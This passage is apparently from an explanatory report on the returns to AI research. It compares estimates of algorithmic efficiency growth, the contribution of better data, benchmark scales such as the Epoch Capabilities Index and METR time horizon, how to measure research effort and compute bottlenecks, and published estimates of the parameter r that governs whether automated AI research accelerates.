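| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Score on a combined benchmark scale | Mostly pre-training | 6 (1–50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | Loss | Pre-training | 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, typical notable 2023 model | Loss | Pre-training | 2.1 (1.8–2.6) |
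| Ho for Epoch AI | General capability | All training | 10 (2–50) |
| Price-based rate in Tadepalli | GPQA Diamond score | Running a model | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |

The last row most closely matches the feedback loop in the earlier equations, where better efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, note that developers train leading models up to 100 times past the point that would make training cheapest, partly to reduce running costs. So some of the fall in running costs may have come from extra training compute rather than better methods.

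### Improvements that pay off only in large training runs

The two Gundlach rows differ because some improvements help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Based on the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing power.

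Suppose a new design follows that pattern exactly and nobody invents anything else afterwards.

| Computing power used by the new design | Computing power the old design would need | Efficiency measured against the old design | Efficiency measured against the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 125,000 | 125 | 1 |

Measured efficiency rises almost sixteenfold with the old design as the baseline and not at all with the new one, and both measurements are correct. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real designs, in which a series of ever larger transformers appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when the baseline is an LSTM and nothing when it is an ordinary transformer.

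This is a problem for effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying them assumes that efficiency is the same for training runs of every size, so that a method twice as efficient needs half the chips. In the table, a developer with one unit of computing power gets only an eightfold gain, however long it waits, and needs more chips to get the rest. Forecasters who hold training compute fixed but assume efficiency keeps growing at its historical rate may therefore credit research with gains that depended on larger training runs.

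Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023, at the scale of a typical notable 2023 model. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of it comes from the move to transformers and the corrected balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as scale grows. The changes that help equally at every scale together give only a 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year. These smaller changes also overlap. In small runs, all the tested changes together, including the move to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7.

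The figure of 9 per cent a year doesn't include everything researchers contributed, because they also invented the transformer. The figures are also a long extrapolation, because a typical notable model of 2023 used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as the largest LSTM in the experiments. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by up to a quarter in either direction moves the 3,360-fold total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers but very little time learning how to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

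Progress on modest targets has sometimes been fast too. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is weak by today's standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

### How much of the progress is better data

The Epoch AI essay points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so scale can't explain all of the improvement. Ho thinks better training data is the more likely explanation. Ho and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that their method couldn't separate gains due to better text from gains due to better use of the same text.

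Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Qwen3, a 2025 model, has nearly the same design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge acknowledged that the argument rested on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. A proper test would train old and new methods on both old and new data, with the same amount of computing power.

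Patel and Han later ran a small version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, and trained models on combinations of the two. In their largest runs, switching from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and switching to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Measured in doublings, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

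The experiment probably overstates the role of data in the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large model, which can absorb more of everything. The test, mostly multiple-choice questions in English, also favoured some kinds of text. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on an older set of web pages. Much research on model design also makes larger training runs possible, but the experiment didn't count this as an efficiency gain.

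Algorithmic efficiency, as usually defined, includes gains from better data as well as better methods. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because measured efficiency rises faster than general ability if developers choose training text to resemble the tests. Efficiency can also look better than it is when some of the computing power isn't counted. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the original training compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

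It's less clear whether data can keep driving progress. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive repeatedly must eventually stop producing gains. They didn't test computer-generated text, which developers now use widely. They also relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that changes to training data are easy to test by experiment. Automated researchers might therefore speed up this kind of progress considerably.

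### How the choice of scale creates or hides a decline

All of these estimates convert performance into computing power, so forecasters can count doublings. Other arguments about diminishing returns use test scores directly, so their conclusions can depend on how the author measures a gain.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares research and development spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence of diminishing returns and against an intelligence explosion.

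A score can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as models approach it. Suppose the score rose from 50 to 66 per cent in one year and from 86 to 90 per cent in a later one. The table compares the two gains on four scales.

| Measure of the gain | From 50 to 66 per cent | From 86 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16 | 4 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 32% | 29% |
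| Increase in the log-odds of a correct answer | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Share of avoidable errors removed, if the best possible score is 93 per cent | 37% | 57% |

Progress falls by three quarters on the first scale and barely changes on the second. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), it falls by a little over 40 per cent. The last row allows for mistakes in the test. If 7 per cent of the questions have a wrong official answer, even a perfect model would score only about 93 per cent. With that adjustment, the later gain is larger than the earlier one.

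With these illustrative scores, El Louadi's spending figures still show a decline in progress per dollar. Percentage points per dollar fall by a factor of about 19, and the share of errors removed per dollar falls by a factor of about five. The second decline is almost entirely due to higher spending. The spending figures are also imperfect, since El Louadi compiled them from different market-research firms in different years.

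However, El Louadi's conclusion about an intelligence explosion doesn't follow. He assumes that in an explosion each improvement would take less effort than the last. In the Jones equation, once AI does the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, even if each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last. The figures support only the narrower claim that AI progress up to 2025 came with rapidly rising spending. They give no reason to think progress would have kept the same pace on a fixed budget.

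MMLU also had little room left to show improvement by 2025. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), which includes much harder tests, the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Progress therefore appears to have accelerated while gains on MMLU were shrinking. The evidence is not strong, however, because their method for detecting acceleration also wrongly found it in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

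### The Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method as that combined scale and lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be linked through a third model tested on both. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, and is 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues (2025) used this method to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models.

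The size of a point on the scale is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI sets it by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A ten-point gain is therefore half the distance between those two models, but ratios of scores are not meaningful, so GPT-5 cannot be called 15 per cent more capable. Equal steps on the index correspond to equal changes in log-odds on any one benchmark, so a rise in a benchmark score from 86 to 90 per cent would count as a little over half as large as a rise from 50 to 66 per cent.

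A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them so far. If the benchmarks leave out some of what makes real work difficult, the index leaves it out too.

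METR's time horizon measures AI capability in a familiar unit, human working time. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the system works for two hours, or that it can do half of someone's job.

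Tadepalli counts 96 tasks with timed human attempts in the January 2026 version, all in software and research. The horizon may be quite different for other kinds of work. It also depends on who did the timed attempts, since an expert new to a project may take much longer than someone who knows it well. Once a system can do nearly all the tasks, few failures remain to show where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Hours of human work also don't measure difficulty, since a two-hour task may be two one-hour tasks in a row or may need an idea that no one-hour task calls for.

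The two measures agree fairly well on which models are better. In the data that Ho and colleagues (2025) used, capability on their scale accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But the two measures look very different on a graph. The leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, which plots as a straight line. That gain corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the time horizon each year under the fitted relation, so a plot in hours curves steeply upwards, while MMLU scores for many of the same models flatten out. The shape of any one of these curves is therefore weak evidence about returns to research.

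Both measures also rise when developers use more computing power, even if their methods stay the same. To isolate the contribution of methods, Tadepalli relies on an estimate by Whitfill and others that algorithmic progress accounts for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizon, with a plausible range of 31 to 71 per cent.

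## Measuring effort, and what can hold it back

An estimate of the returns to research, r, depends as much on how fast effort grew as on how fast efficiency grew. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues converted all R&D spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the going wage. But AI developers spend much of their money on computing power, whose price falls while wages rise.

### What goes into AI research

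The three inputs to AI research are people, computing power for experiments ("experimental compute") and AI labour. People are the easiest to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. These figures include sales and product staff, so they match the growth in researchers only if researchers remained a steady share of the total.

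Experiments use much more compute than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, computer-generated training data, unreleased models and basic research. The total is partly a guess. Press reports put research compute at $1 billion after OpenAI had spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion toward the total.

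Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The same money buys less computation in experiments than in a final run, because chips sit idle between runs and while researchers restart failed jobs and look for bugs.

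This spending is growing quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 at $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure and more than half of its operating expenses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's accounts that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026.

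AI labour has grown fastest of all, from almost nothing. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models, reported that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months. Inference means running a finished model, in this case to write and fix code for OpenAI's own staff. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI gave only the ratio, and a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would mean far less for research than one from 0.5 to 50 per cent. It also warned that such figures alone don't measure research progress.

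A later account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a better idea of the scale. Until June 2026, AI agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in the research organisation. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

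A headcount captures none of this and could even fall while effort rises. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tracking the number of researchers together with how laboratories divide up their computing power and the share of R&D spending that goes on computing power. A laboratory short of money and one automating its research might both cut staff, but only the second would be likely to move computing power into internal inference at the same time.

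### Adding people and computers together

To get a single growth rate for effort, forecasters have to decide how much each input counts. Write L for researchers, E for experimental compute and K for AI labour. Over a short period, the growth of effort is

g_R = ε_L g_L + ε_E g_E + ε_K g_K

where each g is a growth rate and each ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer them from budgets.

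Suppose a laboratory gets as much research as it can for its money. If an extra dollar bought more research when spent on chips than on salaries, the laboratory would move money from salaries to chips, and it would keep doing so until the last dollar bought the same amount either way. Now suppose that experimental compute takes 60 per cent of the budget. Buying 1 per cent more of it costs 0.6 per cent of the budget. Since every dollar is equally productive at the margin, effort rises by 0.6 per cent. Each elasticity therefore equals the input's share of spending, S:

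g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

This assumes that doubling every input doubles effort. The assumption is harmless because the duplication parameter λ already allows progress to rise less than proportionally with effort.

For example, say a laboratory spends a third of its budget on researchers and two thirds on experimental compute. The number of researchers grows 2.5-fold a year, and compute grows 3.3-fold, roughly as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 1.19, and their average, weighted by budget share, is 1.10, so effort triples every year.

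Forecasters can also measure effort by adjusting total spending for changes in input prices. Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing price index that suits AI research. The adjustment could be large. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year. If the price of a given amount of computation fell by 30 per cent over that time, the quantity Anthropic bought rose about sevenfold.

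Weighting inputs by their share of spending is misleading when a laboratory can't buy as much as it wants. Anthropic told investors that it had consistently been short of computing power, as Tom's Hardware reports, and it links its results to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. In a shortage, an extra chip is worth more to researchers than it costs, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. Spending likewise understates the importance of staff when a laboratory can't recruit or train people fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues argue that budgets would still show what a laboratory believes is productive, but that belief may be mistaken.

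Spending shares that change quickly cause a different error. Suppose AI labour grows about 111-fold, raising its share of research spending from 0.1 to 10 per cent while prices and the other inputs stay the same. Weighting AI labour by its old share gives a 0.5 per cent rise in effort, while using the new share gives 60 per cent and updating the weights continually gives about 11 per cent. Combining OpenAI's 100-fold figure with a single year's budget could therefore understate or overstate the rise in effort.

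Even a carefully updated index covers only the past. If AI labour grows 1,000-fold while the supply of chips for experiments barely changes, research will combine labour and chips in proportions that no laboratory has tried.

### How far labour can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. A laboratory that minimises its costs will then use about 20 per cent more computing power per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5 per cent more if σ is 0.5. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

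Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

R = [γE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L includes both human and AI labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on experimental compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas form. The table shows how effort changes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if the two inputs start with equal weights and equal shares of spending.

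| Relationship | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| Complements | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Strong complements | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Progress speeds up by less because some work is duplicated. With λ at 0.6, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast in the top row and about 11 per cent faster in the bottom one.

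The value of σ also changes the r that acceleration requires. Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does, and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the earlier calculations, which left out experimental compute. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of spending, so the threshold is 2 when that share is a half and 3 when it is a third. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and lasting acceleration would require β to be negative, meaning that each doubling of efficiency takes less effort than the one before. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

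A σ below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress. In the third row, effort still almost doubles.

### What the laboratories' budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four laboratories responded to changing prices. They collected figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If laboratories minimise their costs, then

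ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(wage / price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a line relating compute per employee to the price of labour relative to that of compute. Over the decade, computing power became far cheaper compared with researchers, and laboratories gave each employee so much more of it that its share of spending rose. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

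In their other version, Whitfill and Wu count the near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, dividing its research compute by the compute of a full training run. They do this because a test at close to full size needs more computing power as the leading models get larger. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computation got cheaper. Laboratories nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers were of little use without experiments. In this version σ is estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

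The second result barely changes when Whitfill and Wu use only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data, or leave out 2024, when AI might already have been helping. The first result is less secure. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute another way, and a value below 1 implies complements, although they describe the outcome as qualitatively similar.

A good fit can't settle which version is right, because both lack yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu instead set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the second version accounts for training compute, research compute has no independent variation left, and the estimate of σ depends on how headcounts moved with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and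 Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. If the true ratio stayed the same, getting its value wrong would matter little, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

There is some reason to prefer the second version. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. Both versions may still be wrong, because wages, chip prices, staff and training runs all changed together over these years.

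Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories run experiments in which randomly chosen teams get extra researchers or compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. However, doubling may be too small a change for their answers to reveal σ. If labour and compute have equal shares, twice the labour raises effort by 33 per cent when σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent when it is 2, and few managers could judge the difference. A tenfold change would separate the two cases much better.

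### Whether experiments have to be large

The argument that a shortage of computing power will hold research back starts from the need to test ideas at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable past improvements, including the transformer, helped far more in large training runs than in small ones. A laboratory that tests only small models may discard its best ideas and keep ones that stop working in larger models.

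Events at OpenAI suggest that compute is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted where staff could run its new Astra model, after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads OpenAI examined. Researchers used about 85 per cent of the freed compute for other models. They evidently had other work waiting, though the figures don't measure how useful it was. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

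Laboratories also cannot keep increasing their chip purchases at the present rate indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, which gives the leading developers room to take a larger share. After that, their growth will depend on the overall build-out of AI computing power, and companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on it.

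One reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably predict results at full size, the same chips can test a thousand ideas instead of one. Whitfill and Wu include this as a multiplier in their second version, and show that a constant multiplier changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. An improvement that lets researchers work at a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth has the same effect as ten times the research compute, but only once. Sustained acceleration would require AI to keep getting better at extrapolation, and improvements that change how a method behaves at scale are the hardest to test with small runs.

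Better judgment about which experiments to run could also save compute. If one experiment in twenty succeeds and AI researchers can raise that to one in five, the same chips yield four times as many successes. There are signs that this judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But starting from one in twenty, even perfect selection could multiply successes by at most twenty, unless the ideas also improved.

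Labour can also reduce waste, by catching a bug before a long run or by keeping chips busy. Staff at OpenAI say that coding agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Here too, the saving can't exceed the computing power that research now wastes.

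The reply that could matter most is that algorithmic progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow with efficiency, so research can accelerate even if the inputs are strong complements. This argument holds as long as the laboratory can keep learning from models at a fixed level of performance. If it has to test ideas on models about as large as its latest one, and uses each efficiency gain to train a more capable model with the same computing power, the number of full-size experiments doesn't rise.

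These replies make a strong case that AI labour can replace some experimental compute for a while, but they don't show that it can keep doing so as labour grows 1,000-fold. Apart from running experiments that use less compute, each way of replacing compute either has a limit or depends on AI improving at something nobody has measured for long.

### The tasks that AI can't do

The same problem arises within researchers' work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including AI. (He is not Charles Jones, whose equation appeared earlier.) A parameter θ (theta) describes how much slow tasks hold up the rest. His main examples use θ = −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5 between tasks. At this value, research behaves like a series of steps whose times add up.

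Suppose machines account for a third of both the time and the budget, and they become infinitely fast and cheap at what they already do. Removing their third of the time makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the machines' third of the budget on people, which speeds up the remaining steps by another factor of 1.5. Progress therefore becomes 2.25 times as fast, and more machine intelligence cannot make it any faster. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the rest need microscopes, buildings or other equipment, the limit is 1.44 times the original speed.

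AI helps far more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the tasks it already does. In the same example, infinitely capable AI that takes over a quarter of the human tasks raises the limit to 4, and taking over nine tenths raises it to 225. Even infinitely capable AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make a tenfold acceleration possible. If AI took over four fifths, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that acceleration.

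In AI research, running experiments is one of the steps that remain. Suppose experimental compute takes two thirds of the budget, θ is −1, and AI does all the human work instantly at no cost. By the same reasoning, effort rises by a factor of 1.5 if the supply of chips is fixed, and by 2.25 if the laboratory can spend the saved salaries on more chips. Both figures are well below the eightfold jump in the pace of progress that Davidson and Houlden consider most likely. Neither figure includes improvements in how well researchers use each experiment, so someone who expects a large jump has to expect most of it to come from those improvements or from a θ closer to zero.

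Benjamin Jones has some evidence that θ is about −1. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and got roughly that value for the median field. However, that study varied the people on a team, not the machines. He also points out that a computer now does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, and that economics hasn't advanced at nearly the same rate. This is a good argument against expecting progress to speed up as much as a single task does. It is weaker as a guide to the limit, because cheap computing also led economists to take up questions nobody would have attempted by hand.

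He expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in drug development or particle physics. AI research has features of both groups, because researchers write software but find out whether it works by training models. At OpenAI, high-level planning still accounts for very little of what coding agents produce, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These shares may change quickly, and how quickly matters because Tadepalli's requirement is that AI take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

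### How errors in effort distort r

Errors in measuring effort affect r only if they change the measured growth rate. A headcount that is always twice the true number of researchers gives the same growth rate as the correct one, and so the same r. The estimate of r is too high if measured effort grows more slowly than true effort, and too low if it grows faster.

The table shows the effect for the earlier laboratory, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. In the last row, AI labour grows tenfold a year and accounts for 10 per cent of spending, while researchers account for 30 per cent and experimental compute for 60 per cent.

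| What the forecaster counts | Growth of effort per year | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 2.5-fold | 1.2 |
| Researchers and experimental compute | 3.0-fold | 1.0 |
| Researchers, experimental compute and AI labour | 3.4-fold | 0.9 |

Leaving out a fast-growing input is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. Ignoring the fall in chip prices has the same effect, because it hides part of the growth in compute. Using Anthropic's whole compute bill as a proxy for its research also has this effect. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the total bill rose 3.8-fold, while the part spent on training, research and internal use grew faster.

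Other mistakes make r too low. Sales and product staff may have grown faster than researchers. If each agent-workday at OpenAI counted as a human one, total labour would have more than doubled between June and mid-August 2026, but people still had to direct much of the work. If experiments are the bottleneck, a surge in AI labour adds less to effort than its share of spending implies.

For data up to 2024, when AI did little of the research, the most likely error is to count people but overlook compute, which makes r too high. For 2026, r could be too high if a forecaster overlooks AI labour, or too low if they give it too much weight. Even a perfect measure of effort in 2026 would for now give an r that is too low, because the recent surge in effort has not yet had its full effect on efficiency.

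## What past data say about the returns to AI research

Forecasters can estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, fitting the Jones equation to a detailed history of one technology, or directly measuring how much improvement a given amount of research produces. None of these methods has settled whether r for AI is above or below 1.

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis was an early attempt to determine whether machine-learning models were getting harder to find. According to Matt Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, it compared progress in machine learning with research effort, which Bloom and colleagues had not done.

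### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories 2.4-fold. In continuous terms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. Both estimates have weaknesses. The efficiency figure pools four earlier estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. The staff figure mostly covers the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, a mismatch that Tadepalli acknowledges.

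The division works only if both rates have been steady for some time. A recent surge in hiring makes r look too low, but the estimate can also be too high. If a new field has a fixed staff who make quick progress while the easy improvements last, efficiency grows and effort doesn't, so the division gives an infinite r, whatever the true value.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the method to algorithms of all kinds in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which puts r at about 4. Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on this figure, and they are right, because few people with a computer science degree spend their time inventing better algorithms.

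### Fitting the equation to computer chess

With more frequent data, researchers can drop the assumption of steady growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have kept unusually good records.

Erdil and colleagues measured efficiency by the gain in Elo rating (the standard scale of chess strength) from each new version of Stockfish, which gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. Doubling the program's computing power adds about 100 points, so each improvement in the program can be converted into an equivalent increase in hardware. To measure effort, they counted the tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, the platform where they try out proposed changes.

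They then added a random element to the Jones equation, because progress had come partly in jumps. The largest came in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. They searched for the values of λ and β that made the whole record most probable. The best fit has a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28 per cent. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

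Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year by the 23 per cent annual growth in the number of tests gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. The ratio is higher because Stockfish was using up easy gains. With an r of 0.83, 23 per cent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency. Leaving the random jumps aside, the equation implies that growth at 55 per cent a year would slow by about a sixth within a year.

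The fit can separate λ from β because tests and efficiency didn't rise in step. In the data Bloom and colleagues used for the United States economy, research effort and productivity did rise almost in step. Erdil and colleagues calculate that those 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling the two parameters apart. They could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity, which is another reason to doubt the economy-wide β of 3. They could rule this out for chess, although the evidence was weaker than they would have liked.

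The chess result has its own weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when the program seems promising, so that progress partly causes effort, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. The number of tests is also close to a measure of experimental compute, so the result may not show how progress would respond to more researchers if the number of tests stayed the same.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

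For other kinds of software, researchers usually know only the average growth rate of efficiency over several years. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four such fields using Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using data. They deliberately chose a wide starting range, with a 90 per cent chance that r lay between 0.03 and 37. They then narrowed it using one average growth rate per field, and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers.

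The efficiency data were sometimes very thin. For SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years. They based this on the usual pace of Moore's law and another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. For image recognition, they used a doubling time of nine months, for which Tadepalli gives a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Dividing growth rates gives an r of 1.45 if the doubling time is nine months, but about 3.3 if it is four months and 0.5 if it is 25.

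Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same approach for language models in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, and made a new estimate for computer vision. Eth and Davidson instead made a judgment from several kinds of evidence. They started from estimates like these and raised them by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run or in how fast a model runs, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that don't show up as savings in computing power. The estimates mostly miss both kinds of progress. With these adjustments, their best guess was 1 to 4.

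The table brings together these estimates, most of which Tadepalli also compares.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
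| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, running and training costs combined | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | none given | 1–4 |

The ranges for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent intervals, Eth and Davidson's range is a judgment, and the others are 90 per cent intervals. The vision evidence is also the basis for the central value of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's forecasts.

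### Why most of the ranges include 1

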